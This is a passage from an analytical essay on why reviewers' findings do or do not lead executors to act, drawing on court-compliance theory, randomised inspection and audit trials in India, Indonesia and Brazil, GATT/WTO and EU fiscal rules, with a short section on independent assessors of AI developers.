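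The 91% chance that at least one of two enforcers acts assumes that they decide independently. Two ministers from one party, or two investors in one company, tend to refuse in the same cases. If r is the correlation between their decisions, the chance that at least one acts is 0.91 − 0.21r. This falls to about 80% at a correlation of 0.5, and to 70% at a correlation of 1, the same as with one enforcer. Correlation has the opposite effect on a chain in which three actors must all approve a halt. If they always agree, they will approve 70% of halts, rather than the 34% expected if they decided independently. A designer who adds a second enforcer should therefore look for one with different supporters and a different source of funding.

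Each enforcer may also wait for the other. In the last row of the table, the executor loses 13.6 by refusing to act. If the executor believes there is a 40% chance that someone else will stop the activity anyway, that loss falls to 8.1 and the executor leaves the job to the other enforcer. If two enforcers each act 45% of the time instead of 70% because the other exists, together they are no more likely to stop the activity than a single enforcer who acts 70% of the time.

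### Waiting for complaints

Executors also have to notice that there is something to act on. McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) disputed the common view that Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies. It distinguished two methods of oversight, which are summarised in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings, all of which takes time and money. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies for them, so a legislator who seems idle may be waiting for a complaint.

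The theory assumes that legislators care about votes and have little time. A patrol may turn up violations that no voter minds, but a complaint comes from someone who does mind and will remember the response. In the model, a complaint raises A because refusing to act would now offend a known person. It may also raise q, since cases that people bother to complain about are more likely to be serious than cases picked at random.

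Fire-alarm oversight works badly when victims do not know they have been harmed, when they have too little influence for a legislator to fear offending them, or when the first noticeable sign of danger is the disaster itself. It also fails if nobody responds to the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that scholars had explained the institutions of political control well but knew far less about individual legislators' decisions to intervene after an agency had acted. Those institutions sometimes cannot work without such interventions.

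A legislator must also decide whether to believe the complaint, since interest groups have reasons to exaggerate, just as officials have reasons to hide what they know. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, reworked the distinction between alarms and patrols to account for this. Whether oversight is enough to stop expert officials from misleading legislators depends on what legislators can learn from it, and a complaint from a group that protests at everything should barely change q. Some scholars had assumed that such officials would always mislead legislators, so that delegating power meant giving it up, while others had assumed that oversight was enough to prevent this.

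Newer evidence suggests that legislators wait less than the fire-alarm theory implies. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) defines oversight as a series of actions and finds, in an exploratory analysis, that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often and in more ways than scholars had thought. Some of those actions are symbolic, so their number is weak evidence of whether agencies changed course. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, however, Feinstein finds that oversight significantly affects agency behaviour, although he considers Congress poorly designed to provide it.

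### Courts that need the government's cooperation

Constitutional courts face a harder version of the problem because the actor that must carry out a ruling is often the one under review. A court may declare a law void, but the government and parliament that passed it must then repeal or replace it. *Implementation, Public Support, and Transparency* (Vanberg 2009) presents it as a puzzle that many courts have established a claim to review laws but have few means of their own to make anyone comply.

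His answer is that voters can enforce the court's rulings if they support the court enough to punish a government that defies it, and if the political environment is transparent enough for them to notice the defiance. A simple version is A = tS, where t is the chance that voters notice and S is the electoral penalty if they do. Suppose a government sees no danger in its own law, so that q is zero, and would lose 6 by obeying the ruling. With a penalty of 12 and a 75% chance of notice, its expected loss from defiance is 9, so it complies. If the ruling concerns an obscure point of tax law and the chance of notice is 25%, the expected loss is 3, so it evades the ruling. Because the two terms multiply, public support does not protect a court's ruling in a case that voters cannot follow.

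Vanberg studied the German Federal Constitutional Court through a statistical analysis of its decisions, case studies, and interviews with judges and legislators. He found that the interests of governing majorities, public opinion and the transparency of the political environment all strongly influenced the judges' decisions. Because the statistical analysis covers the court's behaviour, it supports the claim that judges expect governments to defy them when voters are not watching. It is only indirect evidence that governments would do so.

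Germany is also a favourable case, because its court has strong and lasting public support. Sternberg (2019), in *No Public, No Power?*, compared it with France's less popular Conseil constitutionnel and argued that some courts lack the support they need to secure compliance. In survey experiments in both countries, he found that a court's endorsement can make a policy more legitimate only if people see the court itself as legitimate.

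Public support may also matter less than opinion polls suggest. *Judicial Policy Implementation in Mexico City and Merida* distinguishes how much citizens support a court from how much political damage they can do to representatives who defy it. S can be small where elections are uncompetitive or voters care more about other issues, even if most people admire the judges.

Publicity can hurt an unpopular court. PoliSciData's *Public Awareness and the Behavior of Unpopular Courts* summarises a formal model in which attentive voters give a government an electoral reason to ignore such a court, and cites supporting evidence from European Union court rulings. The penalty for defiance then becomes a reward, so A turns negative. With a reward of 4 for defiance, the executor in the worked example would lose 9.6 instead of 13.6 by refusing an accurate private warning, and would no longer halt. Publishing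 a finding therefore helps a reviewer only if the audience trusts the reviewer more than it likes the activity.

### Courts whose members enforce for one another

International courts can rarely count on voters to make governments obey them. In 2005, the political scientist Clifford Carrubba modeled how these courts might still secure obedience, and Carrubba and Gabel (2013) extended the model in *Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law*. The model starts with a treaty that each government wants the others to follow but would rather not follow itself. For example, France and Germany both gain if both lower their trade barriers, but each would gain more by keeping its own barriers while the other lowered its.

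In each round of the model, every government privately learns how costly compliance would be for it at that moment, and then complies or breaks the rules. Somebody who suffers from a breach may sue. Other governments may file briefs for either side, and the defendant may try to persuade them that it has a good excuse, largely out of the court's sight. The court then rules, and the defendant obeys or defies it. The other governments punish defiance by withholding their own compliance for a fixed number of rounds, unless the defendant has convinced them that obedience would cost the members more than it was worth. Obedience is worthwhile to the group if

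nb − mc − cᵢ > 0

where n governments each gain b from it, m governments each lose c, and the defendant's own cost is cᵢ. Suppose four governments would gain 3 each, one would lose 2, and compliance would cost the defendant 6. The total is 12 − 2 − 6 = 4, so the others are willing to punish defiance. If a domestic crisis raised the defendant's cost to 11, the total would be −1 and they would excuse it.

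The court cannot push beyond what member governments are prepared to enforce, but it can still be useful to them. Without it, they could not easily tell a government in a genuine crisis from one that was exploiting them, and would have to punish every breach to preserve the treaty. Cases draw everyone's attention to violations and reveal how the other members feel about them. The model does not depend on anyone respecting the court, although Carrubba and Gabel argue that repeated obedience could build such respect over time.

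They tested the theory on decisions of the European Union's Court of Justice from 1959 to 2000. The court leaned further towards a position when more governments had backed it in briefs, and its rulings were more likely to have an effect when other governments supported them. The first result does not prove that judges feared defiance, since they might have followed the briefs for their good legal arguments. The second is harder to explain by good arguments, which give a losing government no obvious reason to change its policy.

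The theory depends on a group of members who will deal with one another for years and can retaliate. It fits a trade treaty much better than a single minister who receives an inspectorate's report. The minister may deal with the inspectors only once over a given issue, and no group of equals is there to punish a refusal.

### Reviewers that expect a refusal

So far the reviewer in the simple model has reported whatever it found. Carrubba and Gabel let the court look ahead. It gains 1 if a government obeys an adverse ruling, loses k if the government ignores it, and gets nothing if it rules for the government. If p is the chance of obedience, ruling against the government pays only when p − (1 − p)k is positive, that is, when

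p > k ÷ (1 + k)

A court that would lose as much from defiance as it would gain from obedience needs a better than even chance of being obeyed to make a demand worthwhile. If defiance would hurt it three times as much as obedience would help, it needs a chance above 75%. The court also keeps its demands small enough that those subject to them would rather obey than be punished.

The same reasoning applies to halt requests. The executor in the first row of the table would refuse a full halt, which costs 10, but would accept a delay that costs 3 and prevents 60% of the expected loss, because the delay saves it about 3.6. Asking for the delay therefore achieves more than an honest demand for a halt. But 40% of the expected loss remains, and the public record shows that the executor followed the reviewer's advice.

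France's rescue of Alstom, an engineering company that employed about 30,000 people in the country, may be an example. In 2003 the French government decided to bail out the company without consulting the European Commission, which EU law required it to do. The Commission declared that the plan would be illegal state aid, but it approved a revised version in May 2004, when the first round of support was nearly over. It never took France to court. Carrubba and Gabel consider it plausible that the Commission feared France would ignore an adverse ruling, though the Commission could also have thought the revised plan acceptable.

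Such caution can make compliance figures very misleading. In their invented example, a government breaks the rules 90 times and would obey an adverse ruling on only 5 of those violations. Potential plaintiffs foresee most of the refusals and bring just 10 cases, including the 5 in which the government would obey. The court foresees refusal in 4 of the other 5 and rules for the government in those. It rules against the government in the remaining 6 cases, and the government obeys in 5 of them. The compliance rate is 83%, yet the court has corrected fewer than 6% of the violations.

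Judges in national courts also seem to hold back. Clark drew on interviews with US Supreme Court justices and former clerks, and on a record of every bill to curb the Court that members of Congress proposed between 1877 and 2006. He found that public discontent, conveyed through hostility in Congress, gives the justices an incentive to restrain themselves. The bills can have this effect even if few pass, because the justices can read them as a sign that the public would not defend the Court.

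Courts can also soften a ruling by wording it vaguely. Governments are less likely to carry out vague rulings than clear ones, so Staton and Vanberg (2008), in *The Value of Vagueness*, asked why judges write them. One reason is that judges may not know which policy would work and want to leave the details to others. Another is that vagueness hides defiance, because it is hard to show that a government has broken an unclear order, but this also removes pressure to comply. Sternberg used machine learning to measure vague language in German and French rulings and found that the courts adapted their wording to the risk of non-compliance and to their own public support.

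Judges can also try to make it harder for the executor to refuse. Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend (2021) describe how courts can draw public attention to a case by holding hearings, writing specific rulings and issuing press releases. So a reviewer with public support can write clearly and invite scrutiny, while one without it has reason to write vaguely to protect its reputation. The weaker reviewer's findings are then less informative, because an executor who reads a mild warning cannot tell whether the danger is mild or the reviewer was afraid.

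If every reviewer predicted refusal perfectly, open conflicts would never occur. *Efficacious judging on apex courts* notes that strong versions of the strategic theory imply that attacks on judges would never occur either. Yet governments regularly provoke courts. In Schroeder's (2018) formal model, they do so even when the court has comfortable public support, because outside constraints limit how firmly the court can respond. Misjudgement would also produce conflicts, and it is hard to tell from the outside which explanation applies.

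### Loyalty and precedent

Executors may also have motives that a calculation about one warning leaves out. A minister may refuse to halt a colleague's programme out of loyalty, even when the evidence is strong and halting it would do the minister little political harm. Loyalty probably contributes to presidents' reluctance to revoke their own administrations' regulations. It can also make an executor more willing to act on a reviewer's warning, if the executor appointed the reviewer's members or belongs to the same profession.

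An executor may fear that granting one halt will set a precedent, bringing ten more requests or leading opponents to use the same power after the next election. If the executor counts those future troubles as a loss of 5, its total loss from halting rises from 10 to 15, and even the accurate warning in the table no longer persuades it to halt. Precedent can also favour compliance. In Carrubba's model, governments obey rulings they dislike because they want others to obey in later rounds.

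If loyalty and precedent count as part of C, the inequality can fit any decision, because an unobserved C can be assumed large enough to explain any refusal or small enough to explain any halt. To be testable, the model has to predict what happens when one term changes and the others stay the same. The study of federal grants to Southern school districts came close to testing A this way. The other terms are harder to isolate in historical records, which is one reason to look at field trials that vary how inspectors work.

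## Randomised trials of inspection and audit

Researchers in a randomised trial decide by lot who receives a treatment, so any later difference between the groups comes from either the treatment or chance. Economists have used this method, or a government's own lottery, to study factories in India, village roads in Indonesia and town governments in Brazil. In each case, a reviewer reported on someone's conduct and another actor decided on the consequences. The lotteries changed how often reviewers looked, where they looked or how honestly they reported, but not the rules for the actor who decided on the consequences.

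### Extra inspections in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants in western India. Its inspectors take samples and write reports, and officials then decide whether to leave a plant alone, warn it, order it to close or have its water or electricity cut off. The inspectors depend on these officials to act, but the dependence is mild because both work for the same agency.

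According to one plant's file, inspectors visited in September 2008, and the board ordered the plant to close the following January. The plant installed pollution-control equipment 16 days later. Inspectors returned twice, the board issued a second closure order in May, and the plant changed its production process within about a week. The board revoked the order in June. The plant responded quickly to both closure orders after doing nothing in response to the first three inspections.

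In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen half of 960 plants. The board had to allocate the extra visits at random instead of sending inspectors where it suspected trouble. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from plants in the treatment group.

Plants in the treatment group were twice as likely to be inspected and twice as likely to receive a citation, a formal notice of a violation. But they were no more likely to be penalised, and their compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Replication Data for: The Value of Regulatory Discretion*.

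The researchers concluded that the extra inspections found too few extreme violators because the board could not aim them. They rejected the explanation that the board was unwilling to act, since it often penalised extreme violators and followed up inspections in the same way in both groups. Suppose, as an invented example, that 450 of 1,000 plants exceed the limit, 50 of them flagrantly. The board inspects the 100 most suspicious plants and finds 70 violators, 25 of them flagrant. It then inspects 100 more at random and finds about 45 violators, only 5 of them flagrant. Citations rise from 70 to 115, but if the board reserves closures for flagrant cases, they rise only from 25 to 30.

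To estimate how much targeting mattered, Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of the board's choices. It implied that half of the plants would normally receive less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, an inspection the board chose reduced pollution by three times as much as one assigned at random. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the researchers observed the lack of extra penalties directly in the trial. They also found that the board's choices were much better than chance but were limited by its poor information about pollution.

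Random inspections produced few penalties partly because the board usually tolerated ordinary violations. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that a pollution reading more than five times the limit lowered the chance that the board would leave a plant alone at the next step by only 16 percentage points, from a baseline of 86%. If the board had closed every plant that exceeded the limit, the extra citations would have led to many more closures.

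The researchers also sent some plants a letter reminding them of their legal obligations. The letters had no significant effect on pollution or compliance. The estimated rise in compliance was 3 percentage points, but the margin of error includes a rise of nearly 8, so the letters may have helped a little.

### Auditors the plants could not choose

The board also receives findings from private auditors. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit an annual audit, but each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave most of them only a formal review, so auditors had little reason to make them accurate. Industry representatives asked the Gujarat High Court to abolish the audits because the board did not follow them up, but the court refused.

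*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of the plants had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had chosen at random. A central fund paid these auditors 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover proper measurements. Plants in the control group paid their auditors an average of about 24,000 rupees, which was often less than an honest audit would have cost. Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random fifth of the readings at plants in the treatment group, without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

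Near the end of the trial, the engineers also re-checked some control plants, which exposed what auditors had been doing under the old rules. The table shows the share of readings for particulate matter, an air pollutant, that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. An auditor who wanted to protect a client without attracting attention would report a figure in this range.

| Plants | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Independent readings just below the limit |
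|---|---|---|
| Plant chose its auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assigned the auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen it, so the change was not simply due to honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

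About six months after the last audits, average pollution from plants in the treatment group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution. A few control plants with very high readings contributed to the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

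The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from plants far above it. This matches how the board used its powers. Closure warnings and disconnections made up less than 10% of its actions over readings below 1.5 times the limit, and more than 70% of its actions over readings above ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from honest reports, while moderate polluters could expect a letter or a citation if an honest auditor recorded a violation.

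The trial did not oblige the board to act on the audits. The plants presumably cut pollution because they expected the board to respond to credible reports, but the researchers inferred this from which plants changed, not from a rise in penalties. So a better finding can change behaviour before the executor acts, provided the executor already has a reputation for punishing what the finding reveals.

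The trial tested the parts of the arrangement together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at plants in the treatment group when auditors' bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, though the researchers did not randomise their timing. The researchers also thought that each part depended on the others. A well-paid auditor still has a reason to please a plant that can dismiss them, and an auditor whose work nobody checks can take the higher fee and invent the readings.

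Two years may also be too short to see how people adapt, since the engineers who re-check readings could eventually collude with the auditors. The study persuaded the board to issue new guidelines in January 2015 that included random assignment, fees that plants could not negotiate and random re-checks, according to *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, a page by the IGC, a research centre that supported the study.

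### Certain audits of Indonesian roads

The Indonesian trial raised the chance of review rather than the reliability of the reviewer. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 villages that were building roads with public money. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects, but in some randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction that an audit was certain. Olken measured theft separately from the audits. Engineers estimated the price and quantity of everything used in each road, and he compared their total with the cost the village had reported.

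Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. The savings were enough to pay for the audits, but the effect was modest relative to the 25-fold increase in the chance of one. Part of the reason may be that village officials doubted the executor would act on the findings. Suppose they believed that only a tenth of damaging audits lead to punishment. If every audit of a dishonest project is damaging, making audits certain raises the chance of punishment from 0.4% to 10%, and more auditing cannot raise it further. Officials may also have expected auditors to miss some kinds of theft. The trial did not vary the punishment, so it cannot separate these explanations.

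Other villages received help monitoring the project themselves, including invitations to meetings where officials accounted for the money. This had little effect on average. Olken found that it reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of spending. If theft had been spread evenly across the budget, halving the theft of wages would have reduced total theft by only an eighth.

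Free-riding may explain the difference. A worker who has not been paid has a personal reason to complain, but a villager who notices too little gravel in the road would bear the whole risk of accusing an official, while everyone would share the benefit of a better road. Many harms that reviewers look for are also spread so widely that no single victim loses enough to insist on a response.

Government audits may also have discouraged villagers from doing their own monitoring. *Monitoring Corruption: Can Top-down Monitoring Crowd-Out Grassroots Participation?* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) re-examined Olken's experiment and found a large effect of community participation in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. This would be expected if villagers and auditors each left the monitoring to the other. The result comes from a working paper that re-analysed existing data,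 so it deserves less weight than the average effects Olken reported.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal audit agency, the Controladoria-Geral da União, selects municipalities by lottery and examines how they have spent federal money. It cannot convict a corrupt mayor or remove one from office. Its findings go to prosecutors and courts, and to voters, who can punish the mayor at the next election.

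*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) uses the fact that the lottery selected some municipalities more than once. Its data cover 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* (Varella, 2020). The study measures corruption using each municipality's latest audit, and compares municipalities that had an earlier audit with those that did not. Because the lottery determined which municipalities had been audited before, the comparison shows how being audited affects later conduct.

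In Brazil, an earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely, both in relative terms. If a typical municipality had 50 irregularities without an earlier audit, it would have 46 with one. If 10 in every 100 municipalities would otherwise have faced legal action, 12 would. The 8% cannot be compared directly with the eight percentage points in Indonesia. Indonesian officials knew that auditors were coming, whereas a Brazilian mayor whose town had already been audited could be fairly confident that the lottery would not select it again soon.

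Voters and courts both learned of the findings, so mayors could have reduced corruption because they feared either one. To separate the two, Avis and colleagues estimated a model in which a politician weighs the gains from corruption against the risk of losing an election and other harmful consequences. They concluded that most of the reduction came from mayors' belief that these other consequences had become a greater threat. The rise in legal action suggests that prosecutors and courts were the most likely source of that belief.

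The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the 8% figure. The lottery assigned audits but not how strict a mayor's judges were or how attentive the voters were, so the split between legal and electoral causes depends on how well the model describes mayors. "Other costs" could also include damage to a mayor's reputation or later career. Still, the result fits the Gujarat audit trial, in which behaviour changed most where officials already used severe penalties.

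### What the lotteries could separate

More findings had little effect in Gujarat when most of the additional ones concerned violations the board seldom punished. More honest findings had a greater effect, even though the plants in the audit trial faced the same board and the same penalties. Accurate findings about serious cases are more useful to a reviewer than a long list of minor ones, at least when the reviewer depends on an executor with a high threshold for acting. The modest effect of near-certain review in Indonesia also suggests that catching more people does not make up for failing to act against those already caught.

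None of the trials isolated the executor's response. In the inequality that describes the executor's choice, better auditing mainly raises q, the executor's belief that a warning is correct. The trials did not randomly vary what an executor lost by refusing a sound finding, or what happened if the executor did nothing. A direct test would send equally serious findings to many executors and require only some of them, chosen at random, to reply by a deadline or publish their reasons. This would be practical for town councils or district prosecutors, but much harder for a national government that regulates a handful of companies.

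The trials also measured conduct already under way, and most possible responses were gradual, such as a plant installing a filter or a village stealing less cement. Halting a major product, by contrast, is a single large decision, and an executor willing to issue routine citations may be unwilling to make it. Even in Gujarat, the board left plants alone after most inspections, although closing any one of them would have had little effect on the state's economy.

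### From factories to AI developers

The conflict of interest in the Gujarat audits has a close parallel in AI. When a developer chooses the outside assessors of its models and agrees terms with them, an assessor who wants further work has a reason to avoid offending the developer. Duflo and colleagues believed this problem exists in every market where the audited party hires the auditor. To adapt their remedy to AI, an independent body could choose the assessors, pay them from a levy on all developers, and have a second team repeat a random sample of their tests.

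Some details would have to change for AI. A pollution auditor can sample a chimney in a day, but an assessor may need months to learn how a company trains and uses its models. Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning financial auditors for longer than a year for a similar reason, since they must learn a client's books. AI also has few qualified assessors, so a lottery might repeatedly select the same ones. Re-checks would be less conclusive too. Engineers who sample the same outlet within days should get similar readings, which they can compare with a numerical limit set by law. Competent teams can disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous even when they see the same test results, because they are predicting what it might do.

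An AI regulator would also target its inspections differently. The Gujarat board had thousands of plants and few inspectors, so it had to choose which plants to inspect. An AI regulator could examine every leading developer, but would have to choose which models, internal uses and safety claims to investigate. The inspection trial suggests leaving some of that choice to the reviewer instead of fixing it by rota or lottery. It does not show how well a reviewer can judge where an AI company's most serious problems lie.

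The largest difference between the Gujarat audit trial and AI oversight is the power of the reviewed party. The plants in the trial each had less than 100 million rupees of capital, about $2 million at the time. They still challenged the audit scheme in court together, though they lost. A leading AI developer can afford such a lawsuit alone, and it can also lobby the legislature that sets the regulator's budget. Its customers may include the government that would have to halt its product. The executor would then have far more to lose by acting than by closing a small dye works, and an honest report may not be enough to persuade it. The Gujarat results are therefore better evidence about how to produce a credible finding on AI than about whether a minister would act on one.

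Researchers could not easily repeat these trials on AI developers either. With six companies, there are only 20 ways to choose three for a new form of oversight. Even if each of the three then behaved better than every one of the others, that result would occur one time in 20 if the oversight had no effect. The companies also watch one another closely, so a penalty for one might change the conduct of all six and leave no untreated group for comparison.

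## What happened when the rules for the second actor were changed

None of the randomised trials changed the executor's rules, but governments sometimes have. The Hepburn Act, for example, made railways go to court to escape an order. Later reforms made trade rulings and fines on European governments take effect unless governments rejected them, and required American bank supervisors to act at set numerical thresholds. In American election law, complainants had a right to sue for decades before some commissioners found a way to make it easier to use. These changes were not randomised, and other things changed at the same time, so before-and-after figures are less reliable evidence of an effect than the trial results.

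### Trade rulings that the loser could block

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods from 1948 to 1994, a government could veto a ruling against it. When one government complained about another, a panel of neutral delegates heard the case and wrote a report. The report bound nobody until the member governments adopted it by consensus, and the losing government was one of those members. It could also block the panel's appointment and any later trade sanctions.

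Section 337 of US tariff law set discriminatory procedures for foreigners in patent disputes. After a European complaint, a GATT panel ruled against the law, and the United States repeatedly vetoed adoption of the panel's report. When the report came before the GATT council for the fifth time, in June 1989, the United States blocked it again (Raghavan 1989, *U.S. Blocks Adoption of Panel Ruling Against Its Trade Law*). The United States stopped blocking the report that November.

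The procedure worked much better than the veto suggests. Hudec (1999), in *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*, counts some 115 disputes in the 1980s and finds that GATT was still resolving over 80% of its cases successfully at the end of the decade. Losing governments felt pressure to comply even with reports they had blocked, once the other members agreed that the panel was right. Hudec attributes this to governments' desire for rules that restrained everyone, including themselves. A law professor who had served on five trade panels, he admits that many of his judgements rest on experience and private conversations. The case counts are better supported, because they come from a database of 207 complaints that Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa describe in *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases*.

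The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the old arrangements in 1995 and reversed the default for adopting panel reports. A report now takes effect unless every member, including the winning government, agrees to reject it. The winner has no reason to agree, so adoption is close to automatic. Complainants also gained an automatic right to a panel and to retaliate if the loser did not comply. In return, losing governments could appeal to a new standing court, the Appellate Body.

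Governments then brought many more cases. Hudec counts each disputed measure once, however many governments complained about it.

| Period | Rules | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–84 | GATT | 9.2 |
| 1985–89 | GATT | 12.8 |
| 1990–93 | GATT | 15.8 |
| January 1995 to May 1998 | WTO | 29.7 |

The caseload was already growing, and Hudec estimates that it would have reached about 19 a year if the old system had continued. That leaves about 11 extra cases a year to explain. Some of them probably came from new treaties on agriculture, textiles, services and intellectual property, which took effect on the same day and gave governments more to sue about. Greater confidence in the procedure may account for the rest. The number of cases is also a poor measure of how often governments obeyed the system.

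Of the last 29 GATT panel reports, members failed to adopt 6 of the first 20 (30%) and 6 of the final 9 (67%). By the time of those final nine, governments had already agreed on the new procedure. Hudec argues that earlier vetoes harmed the governments that cast them by damaging a system they expected to need, whereas these last vetoes did not. The vetoes stopped when the WTO began work. Comparing the WTO only with GATT's final years would exaggerate the effect of the reversed default, because before 1990 governments' expectations about the future had restrained their use of the veto without any change in the rules.

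Governments adopted the reform to stop the United States from imposing trade sanctions on its own judgement, not because they had become more willing to lose disputes. In December 1988 they considered the veto and kept it, because they thought disputes went better when defendants took part voluntarily. They changed their minds less than a year later. Congress had just expanded Section 301, the law under which the United States imposed these sanctions, and the other governments offered stronger dispute rules in exchange for a promise to stop. Hudec doubted that political will had grown along with the legal powers, and he predicted that some governments would refuse to comply with WTO rulings as well.

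### Appeals that nobody can hear

The most serious obstruction came at a step where the old consensus rule still applies, the appointment of the WTO Appellate Body's seven judges. Any member can block an appointment, and the United States did so as judges' terms ran out, objecting that the judges had exceeded their mandate. An appeal requires three judges, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few left to hear new cases.

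Members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore file an appeal that nobody will hear, and the ruling has no effect for as long as the vacancies last. Diplomats call this an appeal into the void. *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), from the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative, says of one dispute that members would consider the report under the reversed default "unless either party were to appeal the panel report first".

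On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. The United States refused again. It says it has identified 56 examples between 2000 and 2019 in which the Appellate Body created rights or obligations that the treaties do not contain, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The American objection may be sincere, but the blockage also benefits the United States when it is a defendant. In February 2026, it appealed a ruling against its tax credits to the Appellate Body while keeping that body empty (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026).

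In September 2026, the WTO's legal director put the number of appeals into the void at 25, including four in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). In *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, Lester writes that losing governments have appealed most panel reports this way. But in the two years to March 2026, members adopted panel reports in five disputes without an appeal and settled eight others themselves, according to WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Some losing governments still accept rulings they could easily block, much as they did under GATT.

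Governments also bring fewer complaints. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases since the paralysis began, or about 8 a year. In the WTO's first years, governments brought about 39 a year, counting every complaint separately. The loss of appeals probably explains part of the fall, but there was also a pandemic and a turn towards unilateral tariffs during the same period.

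In 2020 China, Brazil, the European Union and other members created a substitute by agreeing to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators. By March 2026, 61 members had joined, but the arrangement had resolved only two appeals. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, argues that its main value is the promise not to appeal into the void, which a count of appeals would miss. But it restores the reversed default only between governments that volunteer, and the United States has not joined. In October 2026 members also discussed making panel reports final. This would stop losing governments from blocking rulings by appealing, but it would leave no way to correct a panel's legal mistakes.

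### Fines that ministers had to vote down

Members of the European Union (EU) are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income, and those that use the euro can be fined if they persistently fail to do so. The European Commission, the EU's executive branch, reviews their budgets and recommends what to do. The Council, in which national finance ministers sit, decides whether to act on its recommendations. Under the original rules, each step towards a fine needed a qualified majority, a large majority that takes account of countries' size. A minority of ministers could therefore protect a colleague's country by withholding their votes.

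In November 2003 the Commission recommended stronger measures against France and Germany. Each country could vote on the other's case but not on its own. The recommendations failed to win the necessary majorities, and the ministers in the Council adopted conclusions that put both procedures on hold. The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the EU's Court of Justice annulled those conclusions because the Council had departed from the prescribed procedure. The Court also held that the failure to reach a majority was not a decision it could annul. The Council therefore could not write its own alternative to the procedure, but it could still decline to act. In 2005 governments loosened the rules.

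Governments reversed the voting rule for fines in 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis. The Commission could now propose a fine of up to 0.2% of national income on a country that had failed to correct its deficit, and the fine would stand unless the other euro-area ministers rejected it by a two-thirds majority, as Gros (2016) explains in *The second death of the Stability Pact*. They had ten days to do so, according to *Stability and Growth Pact*, an explanatory note on the Spanish and Portuguese cases. In a separate treaty, euro-area governments also promised to support the Commission's recommendations at earlier stages of the process unless a qualified majority opposed them.

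The new rule was applied to Spain and Portugal in 2016. On 12 July the Council found that neither had taken effective action on its deficit, which triggered the sanctions procedure. Spain's fine could have reached about €2 billion, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes cancelling sanctions against Spain and Portugal* (2016). Agence Europe had reported earlier that month that the chair of the ministers' meeting said the finding could lead "automatically to sanctions". Both countries then asked the Commission to set the fine at zero, and on 27 July it proposed doing so, although observers had expected a symbolic penalty. On 8 August the Council decided not to reverse the proposal, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016).

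The European Commission (2016) concluded that Portugal had suffered neither a severe downturn nor an unusual event that would justify a smaller fine, and it reached the same conclusion about Spain in a separate text. The rules also allowed it to cancel a fine at a government's reasoned request. In its request, Portugal cited its past spending cuts and reforms and promised further measures if the 2016 budget needed them.

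Reversing the default had moved the important choice from the ministers to the Commission. The Commission's proposal now stood unless enough ministers voted to overturn it, even if it proposed no penalty. Suppose that overturning a proposal takes two-thirds of the votes, and that ministers with 60% want to fine a country. The country is fined if the Commission proposes a fine, but it escapes if the Commission proposes zero, because the ministers who want a fine don't have enough votes to change the proposal.

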